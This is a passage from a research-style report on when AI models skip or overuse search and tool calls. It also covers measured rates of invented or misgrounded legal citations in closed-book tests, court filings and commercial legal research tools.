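| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 28.7% | 15.9% |

The hidden states therefore contained better information about when to use a tool than the models' decisions reflected, especially for arithmetic. The evidence is weaker for factual questions, because a simple rule of never searching would produce a mismatch of about 26% for Qwen3-8B and 28% for Llama-3.1-8B on the full set of questions. For Qwen3-8B, the probe improves on that rule only modestly.

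"Knowing" also overstates what a probe detects. The researchers showed that the direction for calls affects behaviour by pushing the hidden states along it, which corrected between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, depending on the model and the task. They had no equivalent test for need and describe that evidence as correlational. The right angles between the two directions are weaker evidence than they might seem, since most pairs of directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. The probe also had fewer than 600 factual questions to train on, so many different sets of weights could fit the data about equally well.

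The mismatch rates come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Cheng and colleagues repeated the probing on Llama-3.1-70B and again found nearly perpendicular directions, but they did not report mismatch rates for that model. Small models may be worse at using tools, so we can't infer from the skip rates above how often a leading model skips a search.

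#### Asking the model first

Cheng and colleagues tested an obvious remedy by asking models whether they needed a tool before they answered. The yes-or-no replies were poor predictors of actual need. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the replies scored between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic, and three of the models scored between −0.04 and 0.19 on the factual questions.

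The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, replied "no" to all 817 factual questions and then never searched. As a result, its total mismatch would have fallen from 30.8% to 27.9%, and an evaluator who looked only at the total would have recorded an improvement, even though the model now skipped every search it needed.

Asking the models first if they would need the tool also changed whether they called it on 18% to 49% of the arithmetic problems and 21% to 35% of the factual questions. A model's reply is therefore a poor guide to whether it will call the tool when a user simply asks a question. For these small models, the reply was also less informative than the hidden states.

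### Rewards for correct answers alone

Developers often train models to use tools by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the training adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, argue that a reward for the right final answer alone leads to too many calls. In their analysis, a call is worth making when:

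P(right with the tool) − P(right from memory) > (λ ÷ R) × extra cost of the call

Here R is the reward for a right answer and λ is the weight given to cost. If the reward doesn't include cost, λ is zero, so the right-hand side is zero. Any gain in the chance of being right then justifies a call, even one from 99.0% to 99.1%.

Their training runs fit this account. The models solved math problems and could run short programs they wrote in a Python interpreter. As Qwen2.5-7B trained on correctness alone, its average number of interpreter calls on competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

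To test whether the reward was responsible, Zeng and colleagues continued the training but deducted 0.05 for each call in a correct solution. Across three benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 5.1 calls per problem to 1.7, and a 32-billion-parameter model went from 2.8 to 1.1. Average accuracy stayed within about a point of its level under the correctness-only reward. The new training also sampled more attempts per problem, but the reward was the main change. This is the most direct test of any of the four causes, and it supports the view that correctness-only rewards produce needless calls.

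Zeng and colleagues also argue that models misjudge what they can do without tools. They measured this ability with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls even on problems where over 90% of its unaided attempts succeeded. On problems where fewer than 20% succeeded, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call, although these were the problems where they most needed help. Training with tools therefore doesn't reliably teach a model when to call one. The researchers suggest that the models wrongly treat the harder problems as solved, but don't test this explanation.

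One experiment tested whether models make too many tool calls because they misjudge their own ability. It used preference training, in which the model sees two solutions to the same problem and becomes more likely to produce the preferred one. The preferred solution made few calls, often one or none, and the other made many. Calls fell by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, which had already been through reinforcement learning with tools, but by only 22.7% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose by 3% and 1%, respectively. Training a model to prefer fewer calls should reduce them whatever caused the excess, so the experiment shows that many calls were unnecessary but not whether misjudged ability caused them.

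#### Accuracy lost on easy problems

Zeng and colleagues found that tools could make models less accurate on problems they could already solve. They classed a school-level problem as easy for a model if at least half of its unaided attempts were right, and as hard otherwise. With the Python tool available, the average accuracy of six frontier models fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on easy problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on hard ones. Six open-weight models lost an average of 14.5 points on easy problems, and four models trained with reinforcement learning lost 3.3. Individual results varied widely; Gemini 3 lost 11.5 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained almost two.

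The researchers think the calls interfere by adding useless text to the model's input, but this can explain at most part of the drop in accuracy. On easy competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.13 calls per attempt, so at most 13% of its attempts included one, yet its accuracy fell by 24 points. Much of that loss must have another cause, such as different instructions in the version with tools. The way the researchers sorted the problems may also contribute. They seem to have used the same attempts without tools to identify the easy problems and to calculate the baseline score. Some problems would have counted as easy because of lucky attempts, and accuracy on those would tend to fall in any new set of runs.

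#### From mathematics to facts

Zeng and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to search engines. Their argument about rewards probably does apply, since nothing in the inequality is specific to mathematics. If developers train a model on questions where searching helps, and don't penalize search calls, the model should learn to search readily. But if the model can already answer most of the training questions from memory, searching brings little extra reward. And if the answer key is out of date, training would reward the model for answering from memory instead of using a correct search result.

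The measure of reliability is harder to transfer from arithmetic to legal questions, because legal dates can change. A model that answered the AI Act question correctly in all 1,024 attempts in June 2026 would have counted as completely reliable, even though the answer was about to change. Cheng and colleagues' ten-run test has the same weakness. Using either method on legal questions requires an answer key that is current on the day of the test.

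### Why skipped and needless lookups have different causes

The inequality uses the true chances of being right. A model can't observe these, so its behaviour depends on something more like an estimate. If the estimate for memory is too low, or lookups have no downside, the model is likely to make needless lookups. If the estimate for memory is too high, the model skips lookups it needs, even when they have no downside.

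Suppose the compliance officer's question about high-risk duties goes to a model trained before July 2026. The model might behave as if an answer from memory had a 97% chance of being right, because its training text repeats the August dates, and a search had a 95% chance, because searches sometimes fail. Searching then appears to lower the chance of a right answer by 2 percentage points, so the model answers from memory. Its actual chance of being right from memory is zero. A time cue in the question might still have prompted a search, but the officer didn't include one.

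Overconfidence is therefore the most likely explanation when a model skips a lookup and gives a confident wrong answer. This is an inference, because Kalai and colleagues measured overconfidence but not decisions to search. The knowing-doing gap is a less likely explanation here, because if a model has seen only the old date, its hidden states may not indicate that it needs to look anything up.

The gap that Cheng and colleagues describe is a better explanation when a model responds that it doesn't know the answer and still doesn't search, as Mistral Small often did on Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news questions. Neither overconfidence nor scoring that rewards guesses can explain those abstentions. But the model's instructions may have discouraged it from searching, so this is not clear evidence of the gap.

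The evidence points most clearly to rewards that don't penalize calls as the cause of needless lookups. But adding a penalty can make an overconfident model skip more of the lookups it needs. Suppose the penalty for a call is a twentieth of the reward for a right answer. A call is then worthwhile only if it raises the model's estimated chance of being right by more than five percentage points. A model that estimates a 92% chance of being right from memory and 95% with a search would search if there were no penalty, but would now answer from memory. If its memory is in fact right only 60% of the time, the penalty reduces calls but leads to many wrong answers.

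## Legal and regulatory answers given from memory

A legal answer usually has to get several details right. To explain when the EU AI Act's high-risk duties begin, an agent needs the right article, the right annex, the latest amendment, the new date and the exception for systems already on the market. If a model recalls each detail correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only about 77% of the time. One mistake may be enough to mislead a compliance officer.

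The answer also depends on the place. For example, the notice a landlord must give to end a tenancy varies by US state, and a model's training text may include far more about New York than about Wyoming. If the user doesn't name the state, the model may give the rule that appeared most often in that text.

Citations are a further problem. Because legal citations always have the same format, a model can easily produce a false one, according to Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects court decisions about AI errors, in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). An American citation such as "908 F.3d 49" consists of a volume number, a series of law reports (here the third series of the Federal Reporter) and a page number. Nothing in a case's name or subject determines those numbers, so a model must either have memorised them or look them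 up, as with the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues used as an example.

A made-up citation can lead to a real page. In 2025, a New York lawyer submitted a brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, 908 F.3d 49. Judge Failla found in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) that the page belongs to an unrelated criminal appeal. Someone who checked only that volume 908 has a page 49 would have missed the error.

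### Early models and American case law

The best-known error rates for legal answers from memory come from *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers drew 5,000 cases each from the US Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts. They put 14 types of question about these cases to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, in more than 800,000 queries. The easiest questions were whether a case was real and who wrote its majority opinion. The hardest were about its central holding, the legal principle that later courts take from it.

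The researchers could compare the answers with existing records for nine of the 14 question types. The widely quoted hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2 come from these questions. Any answer that differed from the record counted as a hallucination, whether it was an invented citation or a wrong choice between "affirmed" and "reversed". Abstentions were rare and did not count as hallucinations.

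The other five types of question had no ready answer key. Dahl and colleagues asked each of these questions twice, with settings that let the model vary its answer, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was wrong. The test misses mistakes that a model repeats, so the results are lower limits on the error rate. The models gave contradictory answers to at least 63% of the questions about central holdings.

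Error rates were lowest for Supreme Court cases and highest for district court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, three of the models did much better on the most prominent tenth. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest cases, and least common for those decided between 1953 and 1969. The higher error rate on new cases is consistent with the problem models have with recently amended law.

The sample was spread evenly over years and places, so it contains many cases that lawyers seldom ask about. GPT-4's 58% error rate therefore doesn't measure how often it errs on everyday legal questions.

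Dahl and colleagues also found that the models tended to answer "yes" whenever they were asked whether a case existed. Because the main test included only real cases, this tendency made them look more accurate than they were. Asking such a model to confirm its own citation is therefore a poor check.

Two further tests used false-premise questions. One asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, and the other asked when the Supreme Court had overruled a decision it had never overruled. The models often supplied the requested detail. Llama 2 rarely did, but on many of the dissent questions it rejected the premise by claiming that a real case or judge did not exist. These replies counted as successes.

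All four models were overconfident. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.06 for PaLM 2, 0.10 for GPT-3.5, 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four, yet its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 19 percentage points on average, a gap that would lead an agent to skip lookups it needs.

These figures describe models from 2023, all of which developers have since replaced. The differences between courts, periods and types of question probably still hold even if the rates have changed, but nobody appears to have repeated the full test on current models.

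### Statutes and precedents in Japanese exam answers

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, studied long written answers, which are closer to what a lawyer might ask a model to draft. They gave 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered every question three times, for a total of 189 answers: once from the question alone, once with sample questions and answers from earlier exams, and once with those samples plus the text of the relevant statutes.

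A law school graduate then checked every law and precedent that the answers mentioned. A mention counted as false if its name or number did not match a real law or precedent, or if the answer's quotation contradicted the original. Of the 2,575 mentions of laws, 381 (14.8%) were false, and of the 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were false.

A difference in repetition likely explains the gap, as it does with birthdays and national capitals. Most precedents appear in far fewer documents than the main articles of a code.

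The rates also differed greatly between models:

| Model | False mentions: question alone | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 236 of 681 (34.7%) | 177 of 574 (30.8%) | 126 of 552 (22.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 103 (11.7%) | 16 of 139 (11.5%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 21 of 144 (14.6%) | 53 of 301 (17.6%) | 18 of 356 (5.1%) |

o3 produced 539 of the 676 false mentions, or 80%, so the overall rates mostly describe that model. Choi and colleagues do not break down the figures for precedents by model.

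GPT-4o had a low rate, but it also cited little law. Given only the question, it mentioned about five laws or precedents per answer, while o3 mentioned 32. The law professors who graded the answers gave GPT-4o an average of 16.2 out of 100 and o3 29.8. A model that cites little makes few false citations, but it may also leave out law that the answer needs.

Supplying the statutes helped all three models. o3's false mentions fell by nearly half between the first and last columns, and about two-thirds of the drop in its false-mention rate came after the statutes were added to the sample answers. Claude 3 Opus cited twice as much when it saw sample answers, and a slightly higher share of its mentions were false. Adding the statutes then cut that share to 5.1%.

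This is close to the best a lookup could do, because one of the researchers had chosen the relevant statutes for each question by hand. A real search would miss some of them and return others that don't apply. But the added text covered only statutes, so the models still had to rely largely on memory for precedents. That may be why more than a fifth of o3's mentions were still false.

Better citations did not always bring better answers. When o3 was given the samples and statutes along with the question, it made far fewer false mentions, but its average score rose only from 29.8 to 30.5. Claude 3 Opus's average rose from 22.3 to 37.1. The graders still criticised how the models applied the law to the facts, a fault that providing the text of a statute does not fix.

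### Closed-book tests of 2026 models

The newest model in the Japanese study dates from April 2025. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions in 17 fields, covers 33 models, including several of the latest. In its closed-book setting, the models answer without documents, so every citation comes from memory. The researchers look up each cited section in a collection of Thai statutes and count it as a hallucination if the law or the section does not exist. They exclude citations that they can't confirm or rule out using the collection.

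| Model | Cited sections that do not exist |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash X Legal | 11.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 19.4% |

All 13 proprietary models and two open-weight models from DeepSeek had fabrication rates at or near zero. The best models of 2026 therefore almost never invent a section of a Thai statute, even without a search tool. The older studies found much higher rates, but they also covered court decisions, which are harder to recall.

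However, this kind of test can't detect misgrounded answers, such as one that cites Article 113 of the EU AI Act for the old date of 2 August 2026. The sections of a law are usually numbered in sequence, so a wrong guess at the number will often match a real section. The near-zero rates show that leading models now almost never invent sections, but not how often they state the current rule correctly.

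When *NitiBench+* gives models a search tool, Qwen3-8B, OpenThai 2.0 Legal and a group of 8-billion-parameter models called ThaiLLM never or rarely use it. Several of these models also have high rates of invented sections when they cite the law from memory. Among the ThaiLLM models, the rate ranges from 2.0% to 23.8%. A designer who chooses a small model for cost or privacy can't assume that it will search more to make up for what it doesn't know.

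Training on legal text doesn't reliably solve the problem either. GLM 5.3 Flash X Legal, a version of GLM 5.3 Flash with extra legal training, invented only slightly fewer sections than the original. *GRACE* (2026), a study of Canadian law, trained a small model, CLeAR-4B, on questions that came with the text of the relevant act. In testing, 19.5% of the model's citations were unsupported when it was given the act, compared with 83.2% when it wasn't.

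When neither model had access to the act, CLeAR-4B also quoted more than Qwen3-4B, the comparison model, averaging 1.4 quoted passages per answer against 0.9. It had apparently learned to include quotations in its answers, and it did so even without a text to quote from. A reader would find these answers more convincing than visibly incomplete ones.

The closest recent test for court decisions is *LegalCiteBench* (2026), which requires models to recall the authorities relevant to a legal issue without any documents. On these tasks, it measures how often a model names specific authorities that barely overlap with the reference list. The rate was 96.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89.2% for GPT-5 mini, and above 94% for every other model tested. The models could have avoided this error by abstaining, but they seldom did.

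The models may have invented fewer cases than those rates suggest, because a real and relevant decision also counts against a model if the reference list omits it. The two named models are older or smaller than the leaders in the Thai test, so it is unclear how well the best 2026 models recall case law.

### Invented citations in court filings

Court records contain errors that people relied on outside researchers' tests. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 and about 1,600, from 35 countries, in June. By 10 October it had 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells access to legal data. The list grew by an average of five entries a day from May to October, although some may concern older decisions.

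Of the October entries, 1,492 were from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. By Vaquill's count, entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

These counts can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. AFP reported in June that cases had increased eightfold in a year. If the number of AI-assisted filings had also increased eightfold, the error rate would not have changed. Courts and opposing lawyers have also become more alert to fake citations, which would raise the count even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

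The same gap affects comparisons between groups. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that half the firms were solo practices and another 39.5% had between two and 25 lawyers. Without knowing what share of all AI-assisted filings comes from small firms, one can't tell whether small firms check less carefully.

The counts also depend on what each tracker includes and how much effort goes into maintaining it. A British tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Charlotin relies partly on tips from readers, and he told Bloomberg Government for *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that keeping up the database was starting to feel like too much. A future slowdown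 in his count could reflect less upkeep as easily as better filings.

#### Whether the tool had searched

The most serious gap for agent design is that the database seldom identifies the tool and has no field for whether the tool searched. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified", and only 117 name one. ChatGPT is named most often, but 30 to 40 entries name products sold to lawyers, some of which fetch documents before answering.

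Knowing which tool was used may not show whether an answer came from memory, since ChatGPT can answer with or without a search. A British case from November 2026 is similarly unclear. A senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian, which understood that the precedent came from an AI response during an internet search. The AI may have added the case from memory or misread a page it had found.

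Some records do show people treating the model as the source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted apparent copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In May 2026, a judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer who had asked Claude to correct false quotations that a clerk had found in a draft, then filed the result without reading it. Asking the model again was not a substitute for checking the court records in either case.

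#### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

The case that produced the *Himmelstein* citation shows how hard it can be to find the cause of an error, even when a judge investigates. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued Affable Avenue and other sellers for trademark infringement. In June 2025, Affable's lawyer filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claim. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist, and it attributed invented quotations to some of the real ones. A lawyer for another defendant noticed the errors and told the court after Affable's lawyer failed to withdraw the brief.

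The court demanded an explanation. Affable's lawyer replied with a document that attributed a quotation to the *Mata* decision, but the quotation came from a law firm's article about it. A month later he proposed another brief, which contained the false *Himmelstein* citation. A real case had almost the same name, but it had different numbers and concerned a different area of law. The case he meant to cite already appeared, correctly, in his opponent's brief.

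At a hearing in August 2025, he said under oath that he had looked for cases with Google Scholar, a general Google search and vLex, a research service with some AI features. He said he had then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, which he blamed for the false citations, and had not checked the citations himself. Failla did not believe this account and concluded that he had used AI to generate the citations and had not verified them.

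She could not reconstruct exactly how this happened, though. Her opinion lists several possibilities that his testimony left open, including that the citations were invented during drafting and that a checking program introduced errors into correct ones. The legal result was the same, because a lawyer must read the cases he cites. The difference matters to a designer, because a required search might prevent a model from inventing a case during drafting but would not stop a later program from replacing a good citation with a bad one.

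On 5 February 2026, Failla struck out Affable's filings and entered default judgment against it, so the company lost without a ruling on its arguments. She chose such a severe penalty mainly because Affable's lawyer kept filing false citations after repeated warnings. On 9 October, she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the errors, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The article notes that such awards may encourage lawyers to look for AI errors in their opponents' filings, which would also add to Charlotin's count.

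### Regulatory questions outside court

A false citation in a lawsuit is fairly likely to be caught, because the other side has a reason to check it. When someone asks a chatbot about a tax deadline, a benefit or a refund, there is no opponent to check the answer, so mistakes are less likely to be recorded and there is little evidence about them.

The best-known case involving a company is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot told a grieving customer about a policy that did not exist. A tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had written. *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (2026), a set of notes for a talk, uses the case as its simplest example of legal harm from AI. But a chatbot can produce a false policy from memory, from an outdated page or by misreading the right page, and the notes do not identify which happened, so the case is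 weak evidence of a chatbot failing to look up the policy.

The Japanese exam offers an indirect comparison, because it includes subjects close to everyday regulation. Administrative law had the lowest rate of false mentions of the seven subjects, but the rate was still 14.8%, even though the exam questions contained all the relevant facts. The rate was 24.8% in commercial law and 41.4% in criminal procedure.

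Members of the public often leave such facts out. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that legal benchmarks overstate how well models would serve people without lawyers, because experts have already put the facts in order and removed irrelevant details. People writing for themselves may bury important facts, omit some, or start from a mistaken idea of the law. When Lou and Shin rewrote a sample of multiple-choice law questions to resemble this kind of writing, all three models they tested did worse.

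They also cite an experiment in which models filled in missing details without saying so and answered in 41.1% of cases. If a tenant asks about a notice period without saying where she lives, the missing detail might be her state. A search might not help her, because an agent that has assumed the wrong state could look up that state's statute, quote it accurately and still give her the wrong notice period.

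## Legal and regulatory answers given with retrieval

Fetching documents before answering reduces errors in legal answers but doesn't eliminate them. Tests of commercial research tools and of systems built by researchers found errors in 4% to nearly half of answers. Another test, of agents that take several steps, found errors in about nine out of ten runs. Much of this variation comes from differences in what each study counts as an error.

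### Commercial legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) reports tests, run between March and May 2024, of three AI products sold to American lawyers. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of court decisions, statutes and regulations before they answer. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, searches only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without any documents.

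Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned law that had changed or differed between courts. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the tests, so they couldn't choose them based on which ones the products got wrong.

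A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support a key point. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. This definition of hallucination is stricter than the one behind some of the vendors' advertising. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which can be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents.

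| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the other three, excludes incomplete responses. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, but only because it seldom gave a complete answer. Its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded nearly half the time.

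GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The closest comparison is with Westlaw's tool, which seems to run on GPT-4 and hallucinated on 33%. Retrieval and the rest of Westlaw's engineering therefore cut the rate by about a quarter. With 202 questions, each rate has a margin of error of almost seven points either way, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger. The researchers also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to guess more.

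Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave each one more chances to contain an error. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

People with legal expertise graded every response. Another grader independently labelled 48 of the responses, and the two labels agreed 85% of the time. Differences of a few points between products therefore mean little, but the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large to come from grading disagreements alone.

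#### Real sources with the wrong content

Checking that a cited case exists would miss many of the errors. Before the main test, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws. The answer presented the standard as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. It linked to a real case that no court had overturned, but relied on that case's description of the older, overruled decision. An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it relies on a genuine page that gives the AI Act's old dates.

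Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the answer, and leaves out cases that Westlaw's database flags as bad law. If so, lawyers get no citation to check for the statements most likely to be wrong.

### The vendors' replies and later products

Thomson Reuters denied the researchers access to Westlaw's AI tool three times, so their first results covered only Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI. The company gave them access after those results came out. Both vendors disputed the findings, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), and Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate. LLRX also quotes a legal technology blog's complaint that the vendors answered with unpublished internal data.

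The vendors reasonably object that the tests are dated. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI just after the tests and a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025. Thomson Reuters released a new version of its assistant, CoCounsel, in August 2025. The rates in the table don't cover any of these products, so they can't show whether a lawyer who buys one today would get better answers.

At least one kind of error has persisted. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The cases it cited were real, so the errors resemble those that Magesh and colleagues found in the older products. The lawyer was at fault for leaving the checking to staff, and one brief isn't enough to estimate how often such errors occur.

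### Claims and answers in a test on European law

Magesh and colleagues couldn't see which passages the products gave to their models, but researchers who build their own systems can. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) introduces a test with 149 questions in English about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 generated the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert checked them.

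The researchers combined two search methods, BM25 and E5, with four models to make eight systems. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. E5 converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers and compares them to find passages with a similar meaning. Each system received the ten highest-ranked passages from the relevant law, each about 600 words or word pieces long.

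*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), a second paper by the same team, analyses the errors. Software splits each answer into claims, minimal statements that can be checked separately, and counts a claim as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

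GPT-5 with BM25 had a claim-level rate of 1.5% and an answer-level rate of 20.1% on the GDPR questions. The answer-level rate is higher because each answer makes many claims, as with OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2.

GPT-5 averaged 17.9 claims per GDPR answer, or about 2,670 claims in all, of which 51 were unsupported:

| Unsupported claims in the answer | Number of answers | Total unsupported claims |
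|---|---|---|
| None | 119 | 0 |
| One | 15 | 15 |
| Two | 11 | 22 |
| Three | 3 | 9 |
| Five | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 149 | 51 |

Thirty of the 149 answers (20.1%) had at least one unsupported claim. The 51 unsupported claims are 1.9% of all claims. The published 1.5% is slightly lower, apparently because it averages the rates of the individual answers, so an unsupported claim in a long answer counts less than one in a short answer.

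Answer length also explains most of the difference between the two laws. On the civil code, 1.2% of the claims made by GPT-5 with BM25 were unsupported, close to its GDPR rate, but only 8.3% of its answers contained an unsupported claim. Its civil-code answers averaged 7.5 claims, fewer than half as many as its GDPR answers. If each of 7.5 claims had a 1.2% chance of being unsupported, about 9% of answers would contain at least one.

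A compliance officer who acts on a whole answer should look at the answer-level error rate. The claim-level rate shows how thinly the errors are spread. Thinly spread errors can be easy to miss, because a reader who has confirmed ten claims in a row may not check the eleventh.

#### What the low claim-level rate leaves out

A claim can pass this test and still be wrong or beside the point. The benchmark paper sorts the claims GPT-5 made on the GDPR questions with BM25 into four groups:

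- 49.6% matched the reference answer.
- 47.5% didn't match it, but a passage that was relevant to the question supported them.
- 1.4% didn't match it, but an irrelevant passage supported them.
- 1.5% had no support in either place, and only these count as hallucinated.

Das and colleagues call the middle two groups incorrect and conclude that models tend to misinterpret relevant passages or generalise too far from them. However, a true claim also falls into these groups if it goes beyond a short reference answer, which is likely when an answer makes 18 claims. The test shows only that the real share of misleading claims is between 1.5% and about 50%. Magesh and colleagues would have counted a claim that relied on an inapplicable provision as a hallucination, so their rates of 17% to 33% can't be compared directly with the 20.1% here.

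The software that checks the claims also makes mistakes. To test it, the legal expert labelled 838 claims by hand. The software recognised only 73% of the GDPR claims that the passages supported. It was worst at finding claims that contradicted the law. It caught one of the seven contradictions in the GDPR set and a third of the 24 in the civil-code set, and most of the claims it flagged as contradictions were not. The second paper also reports a "strict" rate based on contradictions alone, which should never exceed the ordinary rate because it counts fewer claims. But for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% of answers, twice the ordinary 8.3%, so the strict rates are best ignored.

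#### Memory fills the gaps

On the civil code part of the benchmark, a larger share of GPT-5's claims lacked support in the retrieved passages when the search missed more of the answer. With GPT-5 writing the responses, BM25 found passages covering 91% of the claims in the reference answers, and E5 found passages covering 79%. The share of unsupported claims was 1.9% with BM25 and 8.6% with E5. A little under half of the unsupported claims with E5 still matched the reference answer.

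GPT-5 evidently added material from memory, and it added more when the search found less. An agent can therefore run a search and still answer partly from memory. Readers can't easily tell which sentences came from memory, and on this evidence those sentences were wrong or unconfirmed more often than they were right.

Differences in search coverage also complicate the comparison between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, two older open-weight models, had far higher error rates than GPT-5 on the civil code with BM25. But the passages BM25 retrieved covered only about 65% of the reference claims in those two models' runs, versus 91% in the GPT-4 and GPT-5 runs. Coverage should have been the same, since the search method and the questions supposedly were. Either the passages differed or the checking software scored them differently, and in both cases the weaker models may look worse than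 they are.

#### Questions written by an expert

Das and colleagues then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert, half on each law. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

| Model and search method | GDPR, original questions | Civil code, original questions | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
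|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BM25 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5, E5 | 36.2 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4, BM25 | 30.9 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4, E5 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, BM25 | 20.1 | 41.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixtral-8x7B, E5 | 21.5 | 13.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 | 29.5 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, E5 | 48.3 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 33.8 |

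The researchers' conclusion that the main trends held is true of Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest rate on both laws in both sets, but not of the best systems. GPT-5 with BM25 went from the lowest rate on the civil code to a rate as high as that of Llama with E5, while GPT-4 with E5 became the best system on both laws. Longer answers can't explain GPT-5's change, because its answers to the expert's questions were shorter, at about five claims each.

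With 71 questions per law, these rates are uncertain, but a rise from 8% to 34% is too large to be chance. A designer who chose a system based on the original benchmark would have picked the wrong one for the expert's questions. Both GPT models have successors, so the figures are more useful as a warning about benchmarks than for choosing a system.

### Questions with a false premise

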